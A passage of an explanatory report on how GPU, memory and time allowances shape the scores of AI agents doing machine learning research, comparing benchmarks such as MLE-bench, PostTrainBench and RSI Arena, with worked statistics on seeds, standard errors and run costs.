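# GPU and hardware allowances in evaluations of AI agents that do machine learning research

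## Hardware allowances and how they can change an agent's score

A machine learning research agent is a language model joined to software, called the harness, that lets it write code, run it and read the output. Evaluations of these agents set a problem, such as training the most accurate classifier of medical photographs, and score the result. Most of the work is training other models, so an evaluation also has to provide hardware for the agent to train them on. The hardware allowance is the set of accelerators, processors, memory and disk that the agent may use for its experiments. Allowances range from one mid-range graphics card to several data-centre ones, and two agents with different allowances may get different scores for reasons that have little to do with their language models.

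A run is a loop of trial and error. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent. It first drafts several complete programs, each of which trains a model and reports a score on held-back data. When a program crashes, the language model receives the error log and tries to fix the program. Once some programs work, the harness usually picks the best one and prompts the language model to make exactly one change, such as using a different optimizer (the rule by which training adjusts a model), so that the next score shows the effect of that change. At the end, the harness returns the best program found. Fortune (2026) described a simpler version by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, with one file that the agent may edit, one number to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

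### The agent's machine

Experiments mostly run on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training a neural network. A GPU works at full speed only on numbers held in its own memory, which is separate from the computer's main memory. GPUs differ in speed and memory size. Nvidia's A10 has 24 GB of memory, its H100 has 80 GB and its H200 has 141 GB.

The language model that writes the code normally runs on separate hardware in its provider's data centre, so a larger hardware allowance does not change the model's capability. It changes which experiments the agent can run and how soon the results come back. This can matter a good deal because agents spend a lot of time waiting. In the post-training campaign in *Athanor* (2026), agents were reasoning or running tools for only about 9% of some 416 agent-hours, and spent most of the rest waiting for jobs.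 The evaluator pays for the language model by the token (a word or piece of a word), and this cost can be very different from the cost of GPU time. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 choose among nine optimizers using four simulated H100s; the tokens cost about $2, and the GPU time would have cost about $520 at cloud prices. *RSI Arena* (2026) gives each agent separate budgets for model-call credit and GPU time.

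A GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour, busy or idle, while the wall-clock budget is the real time the agent has for the task, however many GPUs it holds. Four GPUs for six hours and one GPU for 24 hours both come to 24 GPU-hours, but the agent with one GPU can read each result before it designs the next experiment, while the agent with four has a quarter of the time to learn from the same amount of computation. Some work also can't be split across GPUs. In one task from Pakhomov and colleagues, forty evaluations take a total of 36.1 GPU-hours, and one of them takes 8.1 hours on its single GPU. Their best schedule for four GPUs takes 9.06 hours, and a hundred GPUs would still take 8.1. A GPU-hour total therefore doesn't fully describe an allowance, and *FrontierCS 2* (2026) gives its budgets as a number of GPUs times a number of hours.

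### Four routes from hardware to score

The most obvious way a hardware allowance can change an agent's score is through GPU memory, which limits the size of the model that fits on the GPU. Training takes far more memory than the weights alone, because the GPU must also hold a gradient for each weight (the direction in which to adjust it) and the optimizer's running averages. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (2025) puts the typical total at about 18 bytes per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 144 GiB before the GPU stores any intermediate results. The recipe in *MegaTrain* (2026) uses less memory but still needs at least 12 bytes per parameter. At 12 to 18 bytes per parameter, a 24 GB card can hold the training state of a model with roughly 1.3 to 2 billion parameters, and an 80 GB card can hold that of a model with 4.4 to 6.7 billion.

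An agent can partly work around this memory limit. Its code can discard intermediate results and recompute them later, or train a small set of added weights and leave the rest frozen. According to its title, *MegaTrain* trains models with more than 100 billion parameters at full precision on a single GPU. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model needs 1.2 TB, so most of it must sit outside the GPU at any given moment. The point at which memory limits an agent depends partly on how many of these methods it knows.

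Hardware also affects how many experiments an agent can run in the time allowed. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, estimate that an agent that runs one experiment at a time gets through only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on heavy tasks. A faster GPU helps any agent by shortening every experiment, but a second GPU helps only if the agent or the program it writes uses it. AIDE's published algorithm proposes and evaluates one program at a time, so a second GPU sits idle unless that program splits its training across both. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, gave AIDE a second GPU and found no attempt to use it in the logs they read.

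Hardware also limits how much training an agent can fit into one run. Models usually improve as they train on more data, and bigger models take longer to train on the same data. In the *MLE-bench* experiments, AIDE had 24 hours per competition, and the harness stopped any single program after nine hours. A network that needed 20 hours on the GPU provided could not finish in one execution, but on a GPU three times as fast it would take under seven hours. Karpathy's fixed time per experiment has the same effect on a smaller scale. A faster GPU completes more training steps in that time, so identical code can earn a different score.

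On some tasks the score is the speed of the agent's code, so the hardware used for timing can affect it. The most common is kernel optimisation, where the agent rewrites a kernel (the small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication) to make it run faster. Because a raw time would depend mostly on the chip, *KernelShift* (2026) divides the time of an expert's version by the time of the agent's, both measured on the same machine. This measurement can be very steady. On one type of Amazon processor, re-timing the same code changed the result by 0.2%, while results varied by 4.5% between three separate runs of the same agent.

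That steadiness disappears if other programs use the chip during the timing. Sharing is still attractive because the timed part of a typical benchmarking command takes only 0.22 of its 2.6 seconds. In *KREX*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran eight commands at once on each GPU without protecting the timings from interference, and the measured times rose to between 1.5 and 3.2 times their true values. The inflation is also uneven, so it can change which kernel appears fastest. One agent's best kernel took 49.0 microseconds alone and its nearest rival took 50.3, but with 64 agents sharing, the readings were 53.9 and 49.3. An agent relying on those readings would keep the slower kernel and build on it. *FrontierCS 2* protects at least the final score by timing submissions on GPUs that the agent's experiments don't use.

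### Hardware-limited and skill-limited scores

An agent's score is hardware-limited if the same agent would do better on a bigger machine, and skill-limited if a better agent would do better on the same machine. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tests for a hardware limit by running its GPU tasks on an A6000, a 48 GB card, and then again on an H100. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested for a skill limit by replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 in their agent AIRA2 while keeping the machine and harness the same. AIRA2's average standing against human competitors after 24 hours rose from the 72nd percentile to the 82nd, so its score with Gemini 3.0 was skill-limited.

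A score can be limited by both hardware and skill. For example, an agent might try to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB card, run out of memory and train a much smaller model instead. At 18 bytes per parameter, the original attempt needs 126 GB, which an H200 could just about hold, so the score is hardware-limited. It is also skill-limited, because a better agent would have frozen the 7-billion-parameter model and trained a few added weights on the same 24 GB card. A score can also be limited by neither, most obviously when it is already at the top of its scale.

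Whether hardware limits an agent's score depends on both the agent and the task, and can change when the agent is modified. An agent that runs one experiment at a time gains nothing from a second GPU, but if someone rewrites its harness to run two at once, hardware may become the limit even though the language model is the same. Finding that extra GPUs don't change an agent's score is therefore weak evidence that the task has no use for them.

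### What a second GPU is worth

Suppose an agent has 24 hours and each experiment takes two hours on one GPU. The agent can run 12 experiments with one GPU, or 24 with two if it runs them in parallel. Suppose also that the experiments are independent, that their results are normally distributed, and that the agent submits the best result.

The expected best of n tries, in standard deviations above the mean, is n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx, a case of the general formula that Cook (2022) gives in *Order statistics for normal distributions*. Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a single try falls below x. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a shortcut that needs only a calculator, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. It yields these values:

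| GPUs | Tries in 24 hours | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.63 | – |
| 2 | 24 | 1.95 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 48 | 2.23 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 96 | 2.49 | 0.26 |

If the tries average 80% accuracy with a standard deviation of one point, the second GPU raises the expected best result from 81.6% to about 81.9%. An agent whose tries averaged 0.3 points higher would get the same gain on the original machine. This gain is small compared with the effect of luck. Each of the 36 tries, 12 with one GPU and 24 with two, is equally likely to be the best, so the one-GPU agent still wins a third of the time.

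Real agents break these assumptions, so extra tries can help them less or more than the table predicts. An agent doesn't always know which of its tries is best, so it loses some of the benefit of making more. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing the final submission by its true test score, which no agent can see, raised the share of medal-winning attempts by 9 to 13 percentage points. A good agent also learns from its results, so its later tries tend to be better than its earlier ones, which the table doesn't account for. The table fits best when an agent doesn't learn from earlier tries. In one version of AIRA2, eight GPUs produced solutions from scratch with no memory of earlier attempts, and tripling the time from 24 to 72 hours raised the average percentile only from 64.0 to 65.2.

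### Medal rate, percentile rank and standard error

Much of the evidence on hardware comes from *MLE-bench*, which Chan and colleagues built to score agents on 75 finished competitions from the website Kaggle. In a Kaggle competition, an organiser publishes data and a metric, teams submit predictions, and a leaderboard ranks them. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a competition ends, and in those cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually a tenth. They grade submissions locally with their own code and compare each grade with the competition's private leaderboard, which is less likely than the public one to reward entries over-tuned to the leaderboard. The comparison with people is approximate, because the test sets are often new and the agents have tools that the original competitors lacked.

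An attempt earns a medal if its score would have reached Kaggle's bronze line, which is the top 40% in a competition with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 places with 250 to 999 teams, and the top 10% with 1,000 or more. The medal rate is the share of attempts that reach bronze or better. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't change when an attempt's score improves without crossing the line. Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer percentile rank, 100 × (N − R)/(N − 1), where N is the number of entries and R is the agent's place. Last place scores 0 and first place scores 100. Bronze begins at about 90 in a competition with 1,000 teams and about 60 in one with 200.

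Which agent scores higher can depend on the measure. On a subset of 30 competitions, with 24 hours each, AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 and eight GPUs reached an average percentile rank of 81.5 and a medal rate of 72.2%. CobraAgent, which used one GPU, had a lower percentile rank (72.7) but a higher medal rate (78.9%).

The same agent also gets different scores on the same task from one run to the next. Evaluators repeat each run with several seeds (starting values for the random numbers) and publish the average with its standard error, which is roughly how far that average is likely to be from the average of endless repeats. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error. The combined standard error of two averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and a gap of less than about twice that could easily be luck. In the original *MLE-bench* results, from models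 of 2024, AIDE had a medal rate of 16.9 ± 1.1% with o1-preview and 8.7 ± 0.5% with GPT-4o, a gap of nearly seven combined standard errors. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it had 7.6 ± 1.8%, too close to the GPT-4o result to distinguish from chance. The 0.32 gained from a second GPU in the worked example would need about 23 runs on each machine to reach two standard errors, so three seeds on one task are too few to show it, though three seeds on each of 75 tasks might be enough.

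Standard errors from different teams may not measure the same thing. AIRA2's medal rate has a standard error of ± 4.7 points, which is the result of pooling all 90 runs (30 competitions, three seeds each) across easy and hard competitions. CobraAgent's is ± 1.1, about what you get by averaging each seed over all 30 competitions and comparing the three averages. If an experiment runs the same competitions on two machines, their difficulty affects both scores equally, so the pooled error overstates the uncertainty in a hardware effect. The error based on seed averages is calculated from only three numbers and can be much too large or too small.

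## What hardware the benchmarks give agents

Benchmarks have given agents anything from one GPU for half an hour to a share of a 64-GPU cluster for six days. MLE-bench is towards the small end. For each of its 75 Kaggle competitions, Chan and colleagues gave the agent 24 hours on a machine with one A10 (24 GB), 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of main memory and a little over 4 TB of disk. Developers can change these defaults, since an agent only has to submit a file of predictions, but Chan and colleagues ask them to report the hardware and running time behind their scores. Two agents on MLE-bench may therefore have had very different machines. AIRA2, for example, used eight GPUs for 24 hours per competition. That is 192 GPU-hours, eight times the default, without counting any difference in speed between the cards.

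Two benchmarks from 2026 also use a single GPU, but a larger one. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent ten hours on one H100 to raise a base model's score on a particular test, such as school arithmetic. A base model can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The benchmark has 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven tests. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took the code of five conference papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method. The agent has to invent a method that beats the older ones left in place. The *ResearchGym* team's own agent had one 80 GB A100 for 12 hours per task, and the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex had the same card for 24 hours.

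Other teams give agents several GPUs. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has six tasks in which agents build parts of the machinery for developing AI agents, each from minimal code. Four of the tasks allow 12 hours on one machine with four GB300s, Nvidia GPUs with 288 GB of memory each. These tasks are training a language model from scratch, preparing a base model for later reinforcement learning, training a coding agent by reinforcement learning, and writing the software that serves a large model to its users. The fifth task, writing a harness for coding agents, allows six hours on one GB300. In the sixth, the agent has four hours to write a program that runs 28 models on 16 GB300s across four machines.

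The largest allowance is in *RSI Arena*, where each of ten agents had up to 1,000 GPU-hours over 144 hours to turn a base model with 30 billion parameters into an assistant. An agent could use eight GPUs at once, plus eight more that the scheduler could take back at any time. A second stage gave each agent another 72 hours and 500 GPU-hours to improve its model using feedback from people who had tried it. The 1,000 GPU-hours were only an upper limit, because all ten agents shared 64 GPUs, which could supply at most 9,216 GPU-hours in 144 hours, less than the 10,000 needed for every agent to use its full allowance.

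Garikaparthi and colleagues also list the settings of two older benchmarks. They put RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, at 640 GB of GPU memory and 8 to 32 hours, and PaperBench, in which agents reproduce published papers, at 24 GB and 12 hours. The 640 GB equals the combined memory of eight H100s, which they name as an example of the heavy hardware that RE-Bench and similar benchmarks require. Their memory column mixes two quantities. For MLE-bench it gives the memory of the agent's card, but for ResearchGym it gives 12 GB, which is roughly what the tasks need, although the card has 80 GB. They also give a single figure for all of RE-Bench, whose tasks may differ in what they need, so the GPU-hours given for it below are best read as a maximum.

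| Benchmark | Source | GPU and memory | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Chan and colleagues | A10, 24 GB | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| PostTrainBench | Rank and colleagues | H100, 80 GB | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| ResearchGym | Garikaparthi and colleagues | A100, 80 GB | 1 | 12 or 24 | 12 or 24 |
| PaperBench | Garikaparthi and colleagues | 24 GB | 1 (assumed) | 12 | 12 |
| RE-Bench | Garikaparthi and colleagues | 640 GB in all | 8 (assumed) | 8–32 | up to 64–256 |
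| Singularity-Bench, training and serving (four tasks) | Zhou and colleagues | GB300, 288 GB | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Singularity-Bench, coding harness | Zhou and colleagues | GB300, 288 GB | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Singularity-Bench, cluster | Zhou and colleagues | GB300, 288 GB | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| RSI Arena, first stage | *RSI Arena* | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, 96 GB | up to 16 | 144 | up to 1,000 |
| RSI Arena, second stage | *RSI Arena* | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, 96 GB | up to 16 | 72 | up to 500 |

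The last column alone isn't enough to rank the benchmarks by computation, because the cards differ so much in speed. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the A10 at 125 trillion. At those rates, ten hours on an H100 equal about 79 hours on an A10. PostTrainBench therefore gives an agent around three times the computation that MLE-bench does, despite giving it less than half the GPU time. Real programs rarely reach the rated speeds, and the ratio between the two cards varies with the program.

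Main memory and storage vary too. An agent on MLE-bench has 440 GB of main memory with its one GPU. In *RSI Arena*, the organisers capped main memory at 64 GB per GPU partway through the first stage, because some jobs had reserved so much that other jobs couldn't start on idle GPUs. That cap leaves much less room for methods like MegaTrain's, which keep most of the training state outside the GPU. Each agent in *RSI Arena* also had only 400 GiB of storage, a tenth of the disk space in MLE-bench.

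### What a full run costs

One pass over MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours (75 competitions at 24 GPU-hours each), and the usual three seeds take 5,400. Chan and colleagues ran their baseline agent, AIDE with GPT-4o, on 36 seeds, using up to 64,800 GPU-hours. A single pass of AIDE with o1-preview also used about 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. For teams with fewer resources, Chan and colleagues recommend the 22 competitions they rate least complex, which cut a pass to 528 GPU-hours.

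ResearchGym is far cheaper. Its five 12-hour tasks take 60 GPU-hours, or 180 for three seeds, and Garikaparthi and colleagues limit model calls to $10 per task in these runs. PostTrainBench takes 280 GPU-hours for its 28 tasks. Rank and colleagues assume a price of $2.50 to $3 per H100-hour, so the GPU costs up to about $30 per task, or $840 for all 28. That cost is about the same for any agent that uses its full time, but model calls cost from under $35 to about $910 per run, depending on the model. A run seems to mean all 28 tasks, since the calls in one logged task with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $4.62 and the same agent's calls cost about $420 per run. If so, calls to the most expensive models cost about as much as the GPU.

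The six tasks of Singularity-Bench allow an agent 262 GPU-hours in total. Zhou and colleagues report using about 350 per agent, and scoring presumably accounts for most of the difference. For example, after an agent submits its prepared base model, the evaluators train the model with reinforcement learning for five hours before testing it. Producing all the results took about 4,000 GPU-hours.

*RSI Arena* took about 13,000 GPU-hours, including trial runs and tests of the finished models. At cloud prices, the whole study would have cost about $47,000, including about $5,000 for model calls and other expenses. The rest works out to about $3.20 per GPU-hour, so one agent's first-stage allowance was worth around $3,200.

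These costs affect how much anyone can learn from the scores, because a team with a fixed budget has to choose between longer runs and more runs. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times each, in harnesses made by the agents' own companies, and ran everything else once, citing cost. In Singularity-Bench, eleven agents at 350 GPU-hours each account for 3,850 of the 4,000 GPU-hours, leaving almost nothing for repeats. RSI Arena ran each agent once. A modest difference between two agents is therefore hardest to distinguish from luck in the benchmarks with the largest allowances.

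### Tasks scored by running speed

When a benchmark scores the speed of the agent's code, the type of hardware matters more than the amount. *GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) sets 50 tasks in which the agent writes GPU code to simulate fluids, deformable solids or granular materials. The agent gets one RTX 4090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory, for 30 minutes if the task is a single operation and 60 minutes if it is a complete simulator. The whole benchmark therefore takes at most 50 GPU-hours. The benchmark also times the agent's code on this card, so the score depends partly on the type of card.

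Sun and colleagues use the same kind of ratio as KernelShift, the expert's running time divided by the agent's, so a score of 0.5 means that the agent's program takes twice as long. When they timed the same expert program 13 or 14 times, the standard deviation was typically 0.9% of the average and never more than 3.0%. They count an agent's program as faster than the expert's only when it is more than 5% faster, so that timing noise isn't mistaken for an improvement.

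Dividing the expert's time by the agent's cancels out the card's overall speed, but the resulting score can still change from one card to another. A GPU fetches data from memory at one speed and does arithmetic at another, and one of the two usually limits how fast a program runs. Suppose the expert's program takes 1 millisecond, limited by fetching data. The agent's program fetches less but recalculates more, and it takes 1.25 milliseconds, limited by arithmetic, so it scores 0.8. On a card with twice the memory speed and the same arithmetic speed, the expert's program could drop to 0.5 milliseconds while the agent's stayed at 1.25, and the score would fall to 0.4. On a card with the original memory speed and twice the arithmetic speed, the agent's program could drop to 0.625 milliseconds while the expert's stayed at 1, and the same code would beat the expert's with a score of 1.6.

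How much the choice of GPU affects these scores probably depends on the task. In GPUPhysBench, agents come closest to the expert on regular grid computations, where memory speed limits the programs and the best agent result is 1.002 times the expert's speed. If the same memory limits both programs, faster memory should help them about equally, and the ratio should stay near 1 on other cards. On one equation-solving task, Claude Opus 5 chose a simple method that needs many steps and reached only 0.049 times the expert's speed. Three other agents chose a better method and reached between 0.241 and 0.303. A different card is unlikely to close a twentyfold gap, so Claude Opus 5's score reflects the choice of method more than the RTX 4090. The scores most likely to change with the card are the ones in between, where the agent and the expert make different but reasonable trade-offs between memory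 and arithmetic.

Singularity-Bench has a speed-scored task measured in dollars earned per GPU-hour. The agent writes software to serve a model with 320 billion parameters, and the evaluators send it recorded traffic from coding agents for 15 minutes. Each completed request earns a fixed price per token. The software runs on four GPUs, so the 15 minutes use one GPU-hour and the total earned is the score. Zhou and colleagues measured $8.18 for SGLang, a widely used serving program written by people. On a slower GPU, SGLang would complete fewer requests and earn less, so the $8.18 depends on the GB300 as well as on SGLang. For their overall index, they divide the agent's income by SGLang's on the same machine. This ratio has the same strengths and weaknesses as the one in GPUPhysBench.

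Part of the score on their cluster task is the share of requests that meet a target for response time. If the target is fixed, even the ratio to a human-built program can be misleading. On fast enough GPUs, both programs would meet the target on every request, and this part of the ratio would be 1 however much better one program was. On very slow GPUs, both might miss the target on nearly every request.

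### Why the authors chose these machines

Garikaparthi and colleagues required their benchmark to run on a single GPU so that other groups could repeat their work, objecting that benchmarks needing something like eight H100s are hard to reproduce. Their filters, one of which excluded work needing more than 24 GB of GPU memory, cut 1,387 papers to 90. The five they chose need no more than about 12 GB. On an 80 GB card, this leaves agents about 68 GB to spare, so an agent that reinvented a paper's method could easily have fit it on the GPU. The single-GPU requirement also means the benchmark can't include methods that only work on large models.

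Rank and colleagues also considered cost. They call ten hours on one GPU practical for large-scale evaluation, but concede that it doesn't match the timescale of real post-training or its use of many GPUs at once. Companies spend thousands of GPU-hours on post-training. The benchmark's largest base models also happen to be about as large as an H100 can handle. At 18 bytes per parameter, training all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model takes 72 GB of the H100's 80 GB.

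Hardware also matters when a benchmark compares agents with people. Chan and colleagues point out that Kaggle gives its users a free P100 with 16 GB of memory. The A10 that agents use in MLE-bench has 50% more. But many Kaggle competitors use their own hardware, which may be better or worse, and they often have weeks or months to work, while the agent has a day. A medal on MLE-bench therefore doesn't mean that an agent did as well as a person with the same resources.

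Zhou and colleagues match the hardware more closely by running the human-built programs on the agents' machine. For the task of training a coding agent, they adapted a published recipe written for eight H200s to the four GB300s and 12 hours that the agents had. Total GPU memory rose only slightly, from 1,128 GB to 1,152 GB. This makes the hardware comparison fair, although a recipe may perform worse on a machine it wasn't tuned for.

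They use so much hardware mainly for realism. They argue that small models and single GPUs made earlier benchmarks manageable for weaker agents, and that such tasks now reveal little about how a strong agent would do on a complete system at realistic scale. Some of their tasks also couldn't fit on a smaller machine. The model in the serving task has 320 billion parameters at one byte each, so its weights alone take 320 GB, more than a single GB300 can hold.

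Training all the weights of the 30-billion-parameter model in *RSI Arena* at 18 bytes per parameter takes 540 GB, or at least six of the 96 GB cards. Six of the ten agents avoided this by training a small set of added weights instead. The organisers say they made the agents share a cluster of 64 GPUs because giving each agent 16 would have taken 160, and because researchers in real laboratories also have to wait in queues and plan around them. The drawback is that one agent's jobs could delay another's, so the hardware an agent got depended partly on what its rivals were doing.

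Garikaparthi and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues disagree about whether an agent that does well on one GPU would also do well on many. It may not, because splitting a training run across several GPUs is a separate skill that a single-GPU task never requires. A multi-GPU benchmark is therefore better for testing whether an agent could do the whole job. But a low score on one is harder to interpret, since an agent with a good research idea may fail only because it couldn't get four GPUs to work together, so a single-GPU benchmark is better for testing the idea.

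The allowances range from half a GPU-hour for a small simulation task to 1,000 GPU-hours in RSI Arena, but a larger allowance isn't necessarily more generous for its task. In the Singularity-Bench task of preparing a base model, agents have 48 GPU-hours on very fast cards and about 700 billion tokens of text to choose from. None of them trained on more than about 13 billion tokens, and Zhou and colleagues say the full collection is far more than the time allows. A Kaggle competition with one small table of data might need only a few minutes of the 24 hours allowed on the A10. Because each team chose its tasks and machine together, comparing scores between benchmarks can't separate the effect of the hardware from the difficulty of the tasks. Separating them requires testing the same agent on the same tasks with different machines.

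## Experiments that change only the machine

The most direct way to measure how much hardware adds to a score is to run the same agent on the same tasks and change only the machine. Chan and colleagues did this for MLE-bench in 2024. They ran GPT-4o in the AIDE harness on the standard machine with one A10 GPU, on the same machine without the GPU, and on the same machine with a second A10. They wanted to know whether their choice of a single A10 affected scores, and whether an agent would adapt to its hardware, for example by training smaller models when it had no GPU.

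GPT-4o's medal rate was 9.1 ± 1.0% with no GPU, 8.7 ± 0.5% with one and 10.2 ± 2.0% with two. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was as good at machine learning engineering without a GPU as with one, because the test was small and the agent had weaknesses that no GPU could fix.

### How big an effect the test could miss

The result for one GPU comes from 36 seeds, and the other two come from three seeds each. The second GPU appears to add 1.5 percentage points to the medal rate. The combined standard error is √(0.5² + 2.0²), or 2.06, so the 95% interval runs from about −2.5 to +5.5 points. This result is consistent with the second GPU having no effect, or with it raising the medal rate by half, from 8.7% to about 13%.

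Adding the first GPU appears to lower the medal rate by 0.4 points. The published standard errors give a 95% interval of −2.6 to +1.8 points for this effect, but that is probably too narrow. A standard error of 0.5 over 36 seeds implies a standard deviation of about 3 points between seeds. Three seeds with that spread should have a standard error of about 1.7, not 1.0, so the three runs without a GPU probably had similar results by chance. A standard error of 1.7 gives an interval of −3.9 to +3.1 points, so the A10 could be responsible for up to about a third of GPT-4o's medals.

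A test precise enough to put a 1.5-point gain two standard errors above zero would have needed about 29 seeds on the two-GPU machine, or up to 104,400 GPU-hours. That is more than Chan and colleagues used for all 36 standard runs.

### Why the GPUs made so little difference

The simplest explanation for the two-GPU result is that the agent didn't use the second GPU, as the logs that Chan and colleagues read suggest. If the other runs were similar, the two-GPU machine was effectively the standard one, and the 1.5-point gap is due to chance. The test would then show that GPT-4o in AIDE didn't use a second GPU, but not how much the GPU could have helped. Agents built to use four or eight GPUs do gain from them.

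The result without a GPU needs a different explanation, since AIDE's programs can use a single GPU with no special effort. GPT-4o may have won most of its medals in competitions where a GPU matters least. Its medal rate was 19.0% on the 22 competitions of low complexity, 3.2% on the 38 of medium complexity and 5.6% on the 15 of high complexity. That is about 4.2 medals per pass from the first group and 2.1 from the other two together, so about two thirds of its medals came from the easiest competitions.

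A competition counts as low in complexity if an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding the time to train any models, so it can still require a lot of computation. One of the 22 has 220,025 training images of tissue samples, which would be slow to process without a GPU. But most of the datasets are small. In their conference slides, Chan and colleagues put the data for all 22 at 158 GB, out of 3.3 TB for the whole benchmark. That is an average of about 7 GB per competition, compared with about 59 GB for the rest. One of the smallest, on cleaning up scanned documents, has 144 training images.

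The machine without a GPU was also fairly powerful, with 36 virtual processor cores and 440 GB of main memory, and the agent still had 24 hours. Decision-tree methods, which often win competitions on tables of data, run well on ordinary processors. GPT-4o earned medals in 18.8% of its attempts at such competitions on the standard machine. A small image network can also train on a few thousand pictures in a day without a GPU.

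At the other extreme, GPT-4o won no medals in object detection, image segmentation or language model fine-tuning, even with the A10. These tasks are among those that most need a GPU, but removing it can't lower a medal rate that is already zero. The rate could fall only in the competitions in between, such as image classification, where GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.7%. Because the experiment compares overall medal rates, a few lucky medals elsewhere could hide a loss on image competitions. A drop in accuracy that didn't take an attempt below the bronze line wouldn't show up either.

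Many of the agent's failures also had nothing to do with GPUs. Only 54.9% of GPT-4o's attempts in AIDE produced a valid submission. Chan and colleagues found that agents in all three harnesses they tried would run commands that filled the machine's memory or disk, which killed the process and ended the run early. The agents also rarely discussed how long their code would take, even though the prompt stated the hardware, the total time and any limit on how long a single program could run.

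Changing the language model had a far larger effect than changing the machine. On the standard machine, o1-preview earned almost twice as many medals as GPT-4o, mostly because more of its attempts produced a valid submission. That share rose by half, from 54.9% to 82.8%, while the share of valid submissions that earned a medal rose by less than a third, from 15.8% to 20.4%. GPT-4o's score was therefore clearly limited by its skill. It is harder to say whether hardware also limited it, because the same agent improved when given more computation in other forms.

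### More time and more attempts

Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24, and raised the maximum number of programs it could try from 500 to 5,000. Its medal rate reached 11.8%, 3.1 points above the standard result. They graded the program the agent had picked as its best every hour, and found that many of the medals came in the first couple of hours. After that the medal count rose slowly, and sometimes fell because AIDE doesn't always pick its best program. If this run used three seeds, as most of their experiments did, the gain is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

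Repeated attempts helped more. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k separate attempts at a competition earns a medal. If c of n recorded attempts earned a medal, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. GPT-4o's pass@6, averaged over the competitions, was 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview's medal rate from a single attempt.

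| GPT-4o in AIDE | GPU-hours per competition | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No GPU, 24 hours | 0 | 9.1 ± 1.0% |
| One A10, 24 hours | 24 | 8.7 ± 0.5% |
| Two A10s, 24 hours | 48 | 10.2 ± 2.0% |
| One A10, 100 hours | 100 | 11.8% |
| One A10, best of six 24-hour attempts | 144 | 17.0% |

The last row is partly a result about hardware, because an evaluator with six A10s could run the six attempts in parallel and finish in 24 hours. The agent wouldn't need to know about the other GPUs. Extra GPUs could therefore raise GPT-4o's score, but only if someone else arranged for it to use them. Even two GPUs would help if each had its own copy of the agent. Each extra attempt adds no more to pass@k than the one before it, so the second must supply at least a fifth of the 8.3-point gain from one attempt to six, which puts pass@2 at 10.4% or higher.

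Pass@k somewhat overstates these gains, because it counts a medal if any attempt earned one, and an agent choosing a single submission will sometimes pick the wrong attempt. By the same reasoning as before, four separate 24-hour attempts would have a pass@4 of at least 13.7%, compared with 11.8% for the 100-hour run, which took about the same GPU time. Some of that difference could likewise disappear if the agent had to choose which attempt to submit.

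The six-attempt figure also shows that GPT-4o's chance of winning a medal varied widely between competitions. If the chance had been 8.7% in every competition, six attempts would have won at least one medal in 42% of them. The actual figure was 17.0%, which means that the medals came mostly from the same few competitions. In most of the others, running the agent again on the same machine almost never won a medal.

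### Whether newer agents would give the same result

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-machine test on MLE-bench with a model from 2025 or 2026. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) attribute the lack of careful comparisons on MLE-bench to cost. Their experiments vary the harness and the language model but always use a machine with one 80 GB A100, 12 processor cores and 144 GB of main memory.

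Published scores can't replace the missing experiment that changes only the machine, because the entries differ in too many other ways. *MARS* (2026) lists the machines behind several entries on the MLE-bench leaderboard. R&D-Agent, with GPT-5, had an older V100 GPU and 12 hours per competition. Leeroo, with Gemini 3 Pro, had an H100 and up to 24 hours, and stopped early once the benchmark's grading code confirmed a medal. If Leeroo scores higher, the reason could be the model, the GPU, the time, the harness or the early access to grades.

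The result may well be different today. In one of the experiments by Brilliantov and colleagues, on 14 MLE-bench competitions, a simple agent with the language model GLM 5.2 earned medals in 55.7% of attempts. An agent that earns medals this often could lose many more of them without its GPU. It can also run its own commands and has a tool that reports how busy the hardware is, so it is more likely to notice a second GPU.

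### Pilot experiments without a GPU

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) took the GPU away from only one part of an agent's work. A research agent can write programs much faster than it can run them, so they had a language model compare the candidate programs and choose which one to run in full. In one version, the model first runs pilot experiments, which are short trials that might use part of the data or fewer rounds of training. It normally has an H200 GPU and five minutes for these trials.

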